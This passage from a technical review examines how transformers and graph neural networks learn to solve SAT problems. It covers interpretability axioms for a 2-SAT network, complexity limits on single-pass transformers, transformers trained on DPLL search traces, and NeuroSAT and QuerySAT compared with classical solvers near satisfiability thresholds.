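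For the 2-SAT network, the corresponding region would be every ten-clause formula on five variables. If clauses can repeat and their order matters, there are 40¹⁰ such formulas, or about 10¹⁶, too many to run one by one. A verifier that could handle both blocks of this small network would replace the error rates with a statement about every such formula.

### More than one program can fit

Suppose each training input is a formula written out twice, and a network uses only the first copy. An interpretation in which the network uses the second copy would pass all four axioms with no errors, because the copies are always identical, even though it is wrong about the mechanism. Inputs whose two copies differ would reveal the error, but the training distribution has none.

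The ambiguity here comes from the data, but it can also come from the translation between network and program, as with the 2-SAT parser. A formula's implication graph holds the same information as its list of clauses, so one can redefine the first step as "build the implication graph" without changing any of that step's error rates. The abstraction function then reads off the clauses and draws the arrows, and the concretization function turns the arrows back into clauses. The axioms therefore give no reason to prefer "parses the clauses" to "builds the graph" unless someone limits how much computation the translation may do. There is even more freedom in describing the whole network, since a program with the single step "decide whether the formula is satisfiable" has an error rate of 0.0024 but doesn't explain how the network decides.

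Only the finer steps tell us about the method, and the two published accounts of the neurons differ on those steps. The fuller account matches the internal states more closely, while the simpler one matches the answers more closely. The axioms measure both errors but include no rule for weighing them against each other or against the extra complexity of a decision tree.

Later work treats this as a general problem. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit (the parts of a network that drive its behaviour) can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can run on several circuits. They add that matching a network to a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network implements it.

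Sun and Toneva therefore ask the easier question of whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it may be. They start from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To apply it, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, so the interpretation stays the same. They then compare internal representations by measuring how well a linear transformation can turn one into the other. If the variants of network 1 are consistently closer to network 1 than to network 2, the two networks probably work differently. If closeness doesn't distinguish the two networks, the method counts them as equivalent. The resulting score, called congruity, runs from 0 for different to 1 for indistinguishable.

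Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to determine whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, then compiled each into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their answers hardly distinguish them, but congruity does. It was high between variants of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting.

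The same approach would suit 2-SAT, although this too is only a proposal. An experimenter could compile one transformer that tries assignments and another that follows implications, make variants of both, and see which family the trained network resembles. This would avoid the need to identify what each neuron does. But the trained network might resemble neither family, and a score can only compare it with the algorithms the experimenter compiled. Compiled networks may also differ from trained ones in ways unrelated to the algorithm.

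### What an account with limits is good for

The 2-SAT interpretation is still useful. Within five variables and ten clauses, trying every assignment is a correct algorithm, and the interpretation provides some evidence that the network does this, which a high test score alone can't. It also shows that most of what the 34 neurons do is more than weighing signs and counting clauses.

The account also predicts how interventions on the network should change its answers to the formulas the account was made for. If an experimenter switches off every neuron that responds to the all-true assignment, formulas satisfied only by that assignment should change from "satisfiable" to "unsatisfiable". Formulas that another assignment also satisfies should mostly keep their answer, provided that some remaining neuron responds to that assignment. The experimenter can tell which formulas belong to each group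 from their clauses alone. A program that matched the network's outputs by coincidence would give no reason to expect these changes.

Palumbo and colleagues also applied their axioms to an interpretation that other researchers had found for a network trained on modular addition. Testing existing interpretations may be the more lasting use of the approach. A claim like "the network tries assignments" is hard to dispute or improve on, but other researchers can check the claim that "on ten-clause formulas from this generator, the predicted neurons are wrong at a rate of 0.182", compare it with a rival account, and measure the rate again on formulas from another generator.

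## Transformers trained to write out the search

The 2-SAT network can test all 32 assignments in a single pass, but with many more variables a network would not have enough neurons to do this. A transformer that writes out its search as text can try assignments one after another, and researchers have trained several to do so on formulas near the threshold.

### What one pass cannot do

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal prove that one pass of a transformer can compute only functions in TC⁰, a class computed by circuits of fixed depth. They assume that the network's internal numbers have O(log n) bits for an input of n tokens. A computer can evaluate these circuits with working memory that grows logarithmically with the input length, so TC⁰ lies inside the class L. 2-SAT is among the hardest problems in NL, which is defined like L except that the computer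 may also guess. Such a transformer therefore cannot decide every 2-SAT formula in one pass unless L equals NL.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) draw this conclusion for both 2-SAT and Horn-SAT in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*. Each clause in a Horn formula has at most one unnegated literal, so it can be read as a rule such as "if a and b, then c". Unit propagation alone decides these formulas. If the usual conjectures hold, one pass of a fixed transformer cannot even finish unit propagation on every formula, let alone search. This limit appeared on a small scale in the hand-set BERT, where each layer could do only one propagation step.

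These results concern worst cases and inputs of unlimited length, so they don't give a size at which a real network must fail. Peng and colleagues do prove one explicit bound without relying on a conjecture. A single attention layer with H heads of dimension d and p-bit numbers cannot reliably compose two functions on n elements if n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p. Composing two functions is like following two arrows in a row in an implication graph. The bound covers only one layer, and for 8 heads of dimension 64 and 16-bit numbers it starts to apply at about 855 elements, far more than the number of literals in any formula in this section.

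None of this applies once the transformer can read its own output. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) compared three transformers on 3-SAT formulas with 4.3 clauses per variable. The first answered immediately, and the second wrote out a DPLL search before answering. The third wrote the same kind of search, but a fixed rule erased the working for each branch once it was finished. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

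| Variables | Answer at once | Whole search kept | Finished branches erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 46 | 84 | 99 |
| 8 | 51 | 63 | 100 |
| 10 | 51 | 50 | 100 |

With ten variables, two of the three transformers score no better than chance, probably for different reasons. The first never learned to decide formulas with five or more variables. The second learned a search that works on small formulas, but at ten variables its text grows to as many as 13,804 tokens, compared with 2,507 when the rule erases finished branches. The length of the text is a more likely obstacle than the logic, because erasing restores the score.

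### How attention checks every clause at once

Pan and colleagues prove that transformers can decide 3-SAT formulas by writing out the search. For any p and c, there is a transformer with 7 layers and 5 attention heads that decides every 3-SAT formula with at most p variables and c clauses, and writes at most p·2^(p+1) tokens before its answer. The length of its internal vectors grows in proportion to p, and its parameter count in proportion to p². The weights depend on p and c, so the theorem doesn't provide one transformer that solves formulas of every size.

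The construction represents a clause as a vector with 2p entries, one per literal, and puts a 1 at each literal in the clause. Another vector has a 1 at each literal that the current partial assignment does not make false. Their dot product counts the literals that could still make the clause true. A count of 0 means the clause has failed, and a count of 1 means unit propagation applies.

If a and b are guessed false in the seven-clause formula from the first section, the counts for its clauses are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3. Clause 1 forces c to be true, and clause 2 forces it to be false. The transformer can write only one of these assignments. If it writes that c is true, the count for clause 2 is 0 on the next pass, so it writes a backtrack token.

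An attention head can compute all of these dot products at once, because attention compares one vector with many others. To detect a failed clause, the head puts most of its weight on the clause with the lowest count. The later layers then choose the next token in order of priority. If every clause has a true literal, the transformer writes "SAT". If a clause has failed, it backtracks, or writes "UNSAT" if it has no guesses left to undo. Otherwise it writes a forced literal if there is one and makes a guess if there isn't. Since one pass covers the whole formula, the worst-case number of steps depends on the number of variables, not the number of clauses.

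Pan and colleagues wrote this procedure as a program and built a tool, PARAT, to turn the program into transformer weights. A version compiled for up to 20 variables and 88 clauses decided all 102,000 test formulas correctly. The theorem's upper bound at 20 variables is about 42 million tokens, but in practice the model never needed more than 8p·2^(0.08p), or about 485, because unit propagation removes most of the guesses.

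The compiled model also shows why fixed weights eventually fail as formulas get larger. Attention takes a weighted average, so clauses other than the one with the lowest count always contribute a little. When Pan and colleagues made the attention less sharp, the model began to make mistakes, more of them on formulas with more variables.

### Learning the search from examples

The compiled model shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. To test whether it does, Pan and colleagues trained ordinary language models with 70 and 160 million parameters on written-out searches. Each training set had 500,000 formulas of one kind (minimal pairs, random or skewed), with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables.

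They scored both the verdict and the trace, which is the text of the search. A trace counts as correct only if every token is a legal DPLL step, though the model may choose the order of its guesses and deductions. The table shows both percentages for 11 to 15 variables, with the verdict first.

| Trained on | Tested on minimal pairs | Tested on random | Tested on skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | 99.8 / 98.7 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 99.4 / 97.0 |
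| Random | 99.9 / 97.6 | 99.8 / 98.0 | 99.7 / 96.0 |
| Skewed | 99.8 / 86.1 | 99.6 / 91.7 | 99.5 / 91.5 |

The results for 6 to 10 variables are similar. Verdicts are at least 99.88 per cent correct, and the lowest trace score, 88.7, is again for the model trained on skewed formulas and tested on minimal pairs. Training on minimal pairs gave the most correct traces on all three tests in both size ranges, so formulas that differ by one literal seem to be useful for training as well as testing.

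The strongest evidence against a shortcut is that models trained only on random or skewed formulas also gave the right answer on nearly all minimal pairs.

The three kinds of formula differ in their signs and pairing, but all have a clause density between 4.1 and 4.4. This narrow range prevents density from revealing the answer, but it also means the transfer results don't measure the effect of changing density.

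A density test wouldn't need longer formulas. The training formulas with 11 to 15 variables have between about 45 and 66 clauses. A formula with 15 variables and 45 clauses has a density of 3, and one with 11 variables and 66 clauses has a density of 6. The variable and clause counts of both formulas are within the trained range, so only the combination is new. A model that had learned DPLL should handle these formulas about as well as the ones it trained on. Pan and colleagues did not try this test.

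### Right verdicts from flawed traces

The model trained on skewed formulas made at least one illegal step in 13.9 per cent of its traces on minimal pairs, but gave the wrong verdict on only 0.19 per cent of the formulas. At least 98.6 per cent of the traces with an illegal step therefore ended in the right verdict. If the model had been guessing after an illegal step, only about half of those traces would have ended in the right verdict.

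One explanation is that many mistakes in a search don't change the verdict. If a formula is unsatisfiable, no branch contains a satisfying assignment, so abandoning a branch too early does no harm. The verdict is wrong only if the model outputs an assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula. If the formula is satisfiable, abandoning a branch matters only when no satisfying assignment remains in the rest of the search.

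Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, measured this asymmetry by giving a search program a perfect detector of dead ends, then making the detector err at random. The formulas all had 50 variables and were satisfiable.

| Error rate | Solved when live branches look dead | Solved when dead branches look live |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 100% |
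| 10% | 89% | 100% |
| 20% | 56% | 100% |
| 30% | 17% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

Missing a dead end only slows the search, because it eventually reaches a failed clause, but cutting off a live branch can permanently lose the solution.

In a minimal pair, every witness of the satisfiable formula must violate the original form of the edited clause, or the other formula would be satisfiable too. All the witnesses therefore agree on the three variables in that clause, and one wrong deduction about any of them rules out every witness. Since nearly all the verdicts were correct, most of the illegal steps were probably less harmful, such as backtracking out of a branch that contained no solution before any clause had failed.

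The model might also work out the verdict separately, with part of the trace having no effect on it. This is less likely given that the networks in Yang and colleagues' experiment that answered immediately performed at chance on problems with five or more variables. But those networks were trained differently, and their failure doesn't prove that Pan and colleagues' models rely on every line they write. A more direct test would be to change a value in the middle of a trace and see whether the later steps follow from the changed text.

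So the models seem to have learned a search that is sound on most formulas of the trained sizes but is not exactly the DPLL procedure in their training data, a difference that verdict accuracy alone would not have shown.

### Same state, different history

A DPLL step should depend only on the formula and the current state of the search, which consists of the partial assignment and the alternatives already tried. But a transformer trained on traces has the whole search history in its input, and nothing in its training stops it from using the irrelevant parts.

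Phua and colleagues tested for this with a six-layer transformer of about 6 million parameters. It chose the variables and values and decided when to backtrack, while an ordinary program did the unit propagation and wrote out the state at each step. They trained it on 5,000 solver traces of formulas with 50 variables and α = 4.0, then collected 28,420 pairs of searches that had reached the same state by different routes. The transformer's preferred next action was the same in only 71 per cent of the pairs.

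Some of this disagreement is harmless, since DPLL may branch on any open variable. But whether to backtrack has a correct answer, which depends on whether a clause has failed. Phua and colleagues measured how often the network rates a state with a failed clause as more in need of backtracking than a state without one. It did so 94 per cent of the time with the history present and 77 per cent without it, where chance is 50 per cent.

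They then changed the attention so that each step could read the formula and the current state but no earlier steps. When the history was deleted at test time, this version solved 93 per cent of the formulas and the ordinary network solved 5 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary network, which had rarely seen a state without its history. The formulas also had planted solutions, so the signs of their literals may have helped. The task was not hard, since simple hand-written rules solved every formula when the same program did the propagation. These caveats don't affect the test on matched pairs, where the network's choices depended on text that a correct procedure would ignore.

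This is a reason to be cautious about any network whose output looks like a search, including the reasoning models discussed in the section on language models. Pan and colleagues' models may have the same weakness, and the matched-pair test would be easy to run on them. Phua and colleagues also trained networks at α = 4.26, but they tested them only at that density, so their study doesn't show how the networks perform at other densities either.

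### Why more variables break the search

Pan and colleagues' trained models get much worse as soon as the number of variables exceeds the trained range. The researchers consider this consistent with their theorem, in which the transformer's size depends on the number of variables. The theorem allows for failure at some number of variables, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on up to 10 should already struggle with a few more. The researchers' compiled model handles every number of variables from 4 to 20 with one set of weights, and the 40 literals of a 20-variable formula fit easily into the trained models' vectors, which have at least 512 entries.

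Lack of space is not a full explanation either. The trained models could handle 850 tokens in total. A 20-variable formula takes up to 352 of them, which leaves about 498 for the search. The compiled model needed at most about 485, so a search as short as that would just have fitted. But positions that late in the text lie beyond most of the training examples, which may well have caused errors.

Small errors that compound could also produce a sharp drop. If the path to a witness passes through M decisions and the model wrongly abandons it with probability e at each one, the path survives with probability (1 − e)^M. With e = 0.01, this is 95 per cent for 5 decisions, 82 per cent for 20 and 61 per cent for 50. Phua and colleagues derive this formula and show that the error rate a search can tolerate shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The search does better on formulas with several witnesses, because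 more than one path leads to a solution. A search with a small error rate at each decision could therefore look almost perfect on small formulas and fail on large ones while following the same rule on both.

These explanations predict different errors. Leaks would mostly make the model answer "UNSAT" on satisfiable formulas, confusion about positions should produce illegal steps on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and lack of space should produce unfinished traces.

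### Traces from a modern solver

In *Large Language Models in SAT Reasoning*, Hyner, Dušek and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 9.5 million parameters to imitate a clause-learning solver on formulas with 5 to 15 variables. They divided the solver's work into the main loop, unit propagation, and conflict analysis (which works out the new clause), and trained on 400,000 traces of each procedure. The model could call a program to insert the correct current assignment or list of clauses, so it didn't have to keep track of them itself.

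The table shows how the model trained on all three procedures performs on traces from new formulas of the trained sizes and from formulas with 16 to 25 variables.

| Procedure | Tokens right, 5–15 variables | Whole trace right, 5–15 | Tokens right, 16–25 | Whole trace right, 16–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main loop | 99.99% | 99.6% | 97.1% | 87.7% |
| Unit propagation | 99.8% | 96.9% | 86.7% | 65.0% |
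| Conflict analysis | 99.6% | 94.3% | 73.2% | 47.1% |

Each trace covers one call to one procedure, and solving a formula takes many calls. On the smaller formulas, the solver makes on average about 8 calls to the main loop, 12 to unit propagation and 4 to conflict analysis. If errors were independent, the model would match the solver on every call for a typical small formula about 53 per cent of the time. The larger formulas need roughly twice as many calls, and the chance falls to about two in a billion. These estimates understate how often the model would solve a formula, because the scores require an exact copy of the solver's text and a different step may still be valid. Even so, a token accuracy of 99 per cent is a poor guide to how well the model carries out a whole search.

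Conflict analysis degrades most on larger formulas. It has to trace a failed clause back through the deductions that led to it, and these chains can get longer as formulas grow. The effect of trace length again can't be separated from that of formula size, because traces for the larger formulas average 3,858 tokens and the model can hold only 4,096. Hyner and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and don't give the density of their formulas.

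High scores on random puzzles can also hide how little search the puzzles need. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) trained a GPT-2 model with 42 million parameters on transcripts of guessing and backtracking. It solved 99 per cent of random Sudoku puzzles and 99 per cent of formulas in 1-in-3 SAT, where exactly one literal in each clause must be true. But simple rules and one well-chosen guess are enough to solve about 99.8 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles, so a model can do very well on them without being able to search deeply.

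### Transformers that repeat one step

A transformer can pass its own output back through the same layers many times instead of writing text. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) applied this idea to Sudoku and similar problems, and reported that running more rounds than in training can improve the results. In *Self-Supervised Transformers as Iterative Solution Improvers for Constraint Satisfaction* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues trained ConsFormer on only a single round. It starts from a random assignment, picks some variables at random and learns to change them so that fewer constraints fail. At test time it repeats this step until it finds a solution or reaches a limit.

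ConsFormer solved 66 per cent of puzzles harder than those in its training set with 2,000 rounds, and 78 per cent with 10,000. The 2023 recurrent transformer solved 33 per cent in its normal setting and 14 per cent with 2,000 rounds. Xu, Li and colleagues suggest that, because it was trained for 32 rounds, it works well only in runs of about that length. *C-voting* (2026) reports that another recurrent model, ItrSA++, also becomes more accurate on hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes when run for more rounds.

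These gains are consistent with the search having had too few steps. ConsFormer learns a form of local search, and randomness matters as much for it as for WalkSAT. When it updated every variable in every round, it got stuck after solving about 20 per cent of ordinary Sudoku puzzles. When it updated a random subset containing at least half of the variables, but not all of them, it solved nearly all the puzzles within 50 rounds.

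Xu, Li and colleagues also tested larger problems, in which the network must color a graph so that no two neighboring vertices share a color. They gave ConsFormer and OR-Tools, a conventional solver, ten seconds for each graph.

| Colors | Vertices | ConsFormer | OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 (as in training) | 81.0% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 100 | 47.3% | 57.2% |
| 10 | 100 (as in training) | 52.6% | 52.4% |
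| 10 | 200 | 11.9% | 10.3% |

OR-Tools, which has no training set, drops as far as ConsFormer does (last column), so ConsFormer's drop from 53 to 12 per cent need not be a failure to generalize. The larger graphs are either harder to color in ten seconds or more often have no coloring at all. With five colors, ConsFormer drops further than OR-Tools, which may reflect a real failure to generalize to larger graphs.

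ConsFormer's tests vary graph size and puzzle difficulty but include no SAT formulas. Running ConsFormer on random 3-SAT at a fixed size and a range of densities would show where it stops finding satisfying assignments, and whether extra rounds move that point closer to the satisfiability threshold.

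## Graph networks and the density at which each solver fails

The experiments with transformers used formulas with at most 50 variables, which is too few for a sharp threshold. Graph networks can run on formulas with thousands of variables, so researchers can measure the density at which a network stops finding satisfying assignments and compare it with the density at which a known algorithm stops finding them. If the network runs the algorithm that researchers attribute to it, the two densities should match.

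### How NeuroSAT passes messages

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, introduced NeuroSAT, the network that most later work builds on. It treats a formula as a graph with a point for each literal and each clause, and a line from each clause to the literals in it. Every point holds a vector of 128 numbers, and each round updates these vectors in two steps:

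1. Each clause adds up messages from its literals and updates its vector.
2. Each literal adds up messages from its clauses, reads the vector of its own negation, and updates its vector.

The network uses one set of weights for all literals and another for all clauses, and it reuses both sets in every round. Once trained, it can therefore accept formulas of any size and run for any number of rounds. After the last round, a small network turns each literal's vector into a number, called its vote, and the average vote determines whether the network predicts that the formula is satisfiable.

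Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on pairs of formulas that differ only in the sign of one literal. Their generator adds random clauses, a little over four literals long on average, until one of them makes the formula unsatisfiable. Flipping the sign of one literal in that last clause gives the satisfiable formula in the pair. Each pair therefore comes from the point at which its formula stops being satisfiable. The training formulas had 10 to 40 variables, the network ran for 26 rounds, and the only feedback was whether each formula was satisfiable.

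On new pairs with 40 variables, NeuroSAT correctly classified 96 per cent of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73 per cent of the satisfiable ones. Its votes start out leaning weakly towards "unsatisfiable". On a satisfiable formula that it gets right, they suddenly all switch to "satisfiable" with high confidence, while on other formulas they keep leaning the same way. After the switch, the literals' vectors fall into two groups, and making all the literals in one group true usually satisfies the formula. Selsam and colleagues recovered witnesses this way for 70 per cent of the satisfiable formulas, so nearly every correct "satisfiable" answer came with a witness, although nobody had trained the network to produce one. These witnesses are much better evidence of search than the overall accuracy of 85 per cent.

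NeuroSAT also solved more formulas when given more rounds, as we would expect if it searches for solutions. It solved under 10 per cent of the satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in 26 rounds, and 25 per cent in four times as many rounds.

The same architecture learned a shortcut when it was trained on different data, in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy by recognizing these contradictions, and Selsam and colleagues think it simply memorized them.

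One limit doesn't depend on training at all, because NeuroSAT gives every literal the same starting vector. Consider the two 2-SAT formulas used earlier to defeat counting rules:

(b ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬b ∨ d) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬d)

(b ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ d) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬d)

In both formulas, b and ¬b each occur twice, the other four literals each occur once, and every clause contains one literal of each kind. After any number of rounds, b and ¬b share one vector, the other four literals share another, and all the clauses share a third. These vectors are the same for both formulas, so NeuroSAT must make the same prediction for both, although only the second is satisfiable. Large random formulas rarely have such ties, and some later networks break them by starting from random vectors.

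### How solutions split into clusters

A formula just below the satisfiability threshold still has a huge number of satisfying assignments, but they are hard to find. At low density, one can turn almost any satisfying assignment into almost any other by changing a few variables at a time while keeping the formula satisfied at every step. At higher density, the satisfying assignments split into clusters, and moving between clusters requires changing a sizeable share of the variables at once. Skenderi and colleagues give the densities at which this happens.

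| | 3-SAT | 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses split into exponentially many clusters | 3.86 | 9.38 |
| A few large clusters come to hold most witnesses (condensation) | 3.86 | 9.547 |
| Satisfiability threshold | 4.267 | 9.931 |

Clustering can trap local search, which changes an assignment in small steps. Assignments that violate only a few clauses also form separate groups, many of which contain no witness, and local search would have to violate many more clauses before it could leave one. Clustering can also cause algorithms that fix variables one at a time to fail. Within a cluster, many variables may be frozen at a single value, and the frozen values differ between clusters, so a few early choices that suit different clusters can rule out every witness.

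Clustering at most partly explains where solvers fail, and *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) calls its link to hardness hypothetical. *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (2025) describes solving beyond condensation as almost impossible for existing algorithms when clauses have four or more literals. But the best classical solvers tested by Skenderi and colleagues got well past condensation on 4-SAT, reaching densities of 9.7 and 9.8.

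### Reading an algorithmic threshold

A solver's algorithmic threshold is the density above which it stops finding witnesses for large random formulas. Researchers estimate it by plotting the share of formulas solved against density, with a separate curve for each formula size. Suppose a solver's success rate at α = 4.0 rises from 90 to 97 per cent as formulas grow from 256 to 1,024 variables, while its rate at α = 4.2 falls from 40 to 20 per cent. The curves for the two sizes then cross between these densities. If the curves for larger sizes cross at the same density, that density is the threshold. If the curves keep moving to lower densities without crossing, they give only an upper bound on the threshold.

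The density at which a solver fails depends on how many steps it may take. Skenderi and colleagues tested a local search on graph coloring with five colors, where the average number of neighbors per vertex serves as the density. With 12.5 neighbors, the number of passes over the graph needed to find a coloring levels off as graphs grow. With 13.0 it grows almost in proportion to the number of vertices, and with 13.5 it grows faster than any power of that number. At 13.0, the search would therefore fail on large graphs if the number of passes were fixed, but it could succeed if that number grew with the graph.

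For this reason, they gave every solver more steps on larger formulas. With N variables, the networks ran for 2N rounds, simulated annealing for 1,000N passes and focused Metropolis search for 100N passes. Simulated annealing proposes random flips and accepts fewer harmful ones as it goes. Focused Metropolis search, a relative of WalkSAT, picks a random variable from a random failing clause and flips it if this does not increase the number of failing clauses. On 3-SAT, it accepts a flip that would add one failing clause 37 per cent of the time, and a flip that would add two 14 per cent of the time.

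### Networks against classical solvers

Skenderi and colleagues trained their networks on formulas with 16 to 256 variables, at densities from 3 to 5 for 3-SAT and from 8 to 10 for 4-SAT. Their test formulas have up to 16,384 variables, but they report network scores only for formulas with up to 1,024.

They also replaced NeuroSAT's original training signal. Their version outputs the probability that each variable is true. Multiplying the probabilities that a clause's literals are false gives the probability that the clause fails, and one minus this product is V, the probability that the clause is satisfied. Training minimizes the sum of −log V over all clauses, which is zero only at a witness. This worked much better than training the network to copy a solver's witness.

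Copying may do worse because it penalizes a network for finding a witness other than the solver's. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) tried comparing the network's output with the nearest witness instead of a fixed one. This raised their network's success rate from 26 to 48 per cent on satisfiable 3-SAT formulas with 100 variables.

*Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (Ozolins, Freivalds and colleagues, 2021) introduced QuerySAT, the other network in the comparison. In every round, QuerySAT proposes an assignment, computes the same kind of loss for it, and uses the result in its next update. NeuroSAT gets no such feedback while it runs.

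| Solver | 3-SAT threshold | 4-SAT threshold | 3-SAT solved, up to 256 variables | 4-SAT solved, up to 256 | 3-SAT solved, 512 and 1,024 | 4-SAT solved, 512 and 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | at most 8.1 | 84.5% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 15.3% |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 9.1 | 92.4% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 60.0% |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 | 98.8% | 82.6% | 95.3% | 81.3% |
| Focused Metropolis search | 4.2 | 9.8 | 99.98% | 95.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

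The percentages count only formulas that at least one solver satisfied. Most of the hard ones were included because longer runs of focused Metropolis search had solved them, which partly explains that solver's high score. This selection doesn't affect the thresholds. The networks did worse despite running for longer. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables and α = 4.1, focused Metropolis search took 1.8 seconds on average, NeuroSAT took 15 and QuerySAT took 134.

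On 3-SAT, QuerySAT reaches 96 per cent of the satisfiability threshold, close to the 98 per cent reached by focused Metropolis search, the best classical solver. On 4-SAT, focused Metropolis search reaches 99 per cent, but QuerySAT drops to 92 and NeuroSAT to 82 at most. NeuroSAT's true figure may be much lower, because the tests did not cover densities below 8. Skenderi and colleagues attribute the difference between 3-SAT and 4-SAT to how solutions cluster, which in 3-SAT lets many classical algorithms get close to the threshold. They criticize earlier work on neural solvers for relying mainly on 3-SAT, the easier case.

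The networks also trained on only half as many 4-SAT formulas, which may explain part of the gap. The smaller training set is less likely to explain why NeuroSAT's 4-SAT score fell by two thirds on larger formulas while QuerySAT's fell by a tenth, since both trained on the same set.

The networks do not consistently fail near the density at which solutions form clusters. NeuroSAT's 3-SAT threshold of 3.8 is close to the clustering density of 3.86, but on 4-SAT it fails by 8.1, well below the clustering density of 9.38. QuerySAT keeps working past the clustering density on 3-SAT but fails below it on 4-SAT.

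### What theory rules out

Gamarnik's *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks* (2023) proves a limit on these networks using the overlap gap property. A problem has this property if any two sufficiently good solutions are either very similar or very different. This prevents local algorithms, which set each variable using only a fixed-size neighborhood in the graph, from finding such solutions.

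Roughly, the proof replaces the problem's random constraints a few at a time until none of the originals remain. A local algorithm's output changes only slightly with each replacement, but by the end it has changed a lot. So at some point the output must be at a forbidden distance from the original output, which is impossible if all the outputs are good solutions. The proof needs a version of the gap that holds across the whole sequence of problems. A graph network with a fixed number of rounds is a local algorithm, because each round carries information only one step further.

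The theorem doesn't explain the scores in the table. Skenderi and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply if the number of rounds grows with formula size, and Gamarnik notes that most overlap gap results require variables to occur in a very large number of constraints. Even with a fixed number of rounds, a network is hardly local on formulas of these sizes. At α = 4.2, each literal shares clauses with about a dozen others, so four or five rounds can carry information across most of a formula with 16,384 variables. A network with 32 rounds would be local only on formulas with roughly 10^35 variables.

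### The concept of support

Shoham and colleagues tried to identify which algorithm NeuroSAT learned. They used a version trained to predict satisfiability, as in the original work, and ran it for 500 rounds on formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables. The formulas were sparse (α from 0.5 to 1.6), dense (3.75 to 4.25) or planted (4.5 to 15.5).

Their central concept is support, where a variable supports a clause if it supplies the clause's only true literal. Flipping a variable that supports no clauses doesn't make any satisfied clause false. A variable that supports many clauses probably either has the correct value or belongs to a larger group of variables with wrong values.

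Two directions account for about 98 per cent of the variation among the 128-number vectors. The sign of a literal's position along the main direction gives its current truth value, and its distance from zero grows with its variable's support. A clause's position along the main direction also indicates whether it has exactly one true literal. This test correctly identified 61 per cent of such clauses in sparse formulas, 89 per cent in dense ones and 97 per cent in planted ones.

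The network encodes support less clearly in failed runs. In successful runs on dense formulas, 76 per cent of the variables that supported one clause were in the expected range. This fell to 60 per cent in runs that ended close to a witness and 43 per cent in runs that ended far from one. The unclear encoding may cause the failures, but a network that is stuck for another reason might also have disordered vectors.

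In a more direct test, Shoham and colleagues took planted formulas with about 15,000 clauses and found fixed variables, which have the same value in every witness. They then added one clause that contradicts three of these variables, making the formula unsatisfiable. NeuroSAT moved those three variables into the range for zero support. When the three variables were not fixed, the formula stayed satisfiable and NeuroSAT did not move them into that range. The pattern held in the 100 plots they inspected by eye.

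From these findings they rewrote the network as a textbook algorithm:

1. Give every variable its more frequent sign.
2. For about 30 rounds, compute each variable's support while flipping tens of variables per round.
3. From then on, flip variables at random, favoring those with little or no support.

The starting point probably comes more from the architecture than from training. All literals begin with the same vector, so after one round on a 3-SAT formula, a literal's vector can depend only on how many clauses contain it. Any assignment read from these vectors has to come from comparing the counts for x and ¬x, and the obvious way to compare them is a majority vote.

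NeuroSAT's perfect score on most planted formulas is also less impressive because the network starts from a majority vote, and simple planting makes a variable's signs in the formula a clue to its value in the planted solution.

The last step resembles WalkSAT, which Shoham and colleagues used it to improve. Their version flips a variable with no support two thirds of the time and a variable with a support of one otherwise. On formulas with 1,500 variables and α = 4.1, it found a satisfying assignment about 1.5 times as fast as WalkSAT, but NeuroSAT was faster still. Much of NeuroSAT's progress comes in the first 30 rounds, and Shoham and colleagues make no claim about how it chooses its flips in those rounds. They present the textbook version as a guide to the network's principles, not an exact copy.

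### Other accounts of the same network

Selsam and colleagues compared NeuroSAT with survey propagation, a message-passing algorithm from physics. In survey propagation, each clause sends each of its variables the probability that no other variable will satisfy the clause. The algorithm updates these messages until they stop changing, fixes the variable most strongly biased towards one value, and starts again. On 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded problems on ten-vertex graphs, NeuroSAT solved 85 per cent and survey propagation solved none. Selsam and colleagues concluded that NeuroSAT had learned a qualitatively different algorithm.

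That comparison is weaker than it looks, because survey propagation assumes that the formula's graph has few short loops, and formulas built from ten-vertex graphs have many. The effect of size is better evidence. On random formulas, Skenderi and colleagues found that survey propagation improves as formulas grow, because short loops become rarer, and it reaches densities of 4.2 on 3-SAT and 9.7 on 4-SAT. If NeuroSAT ran survey propagation's equations, it should also improve as formulas grow, but it gets worse.

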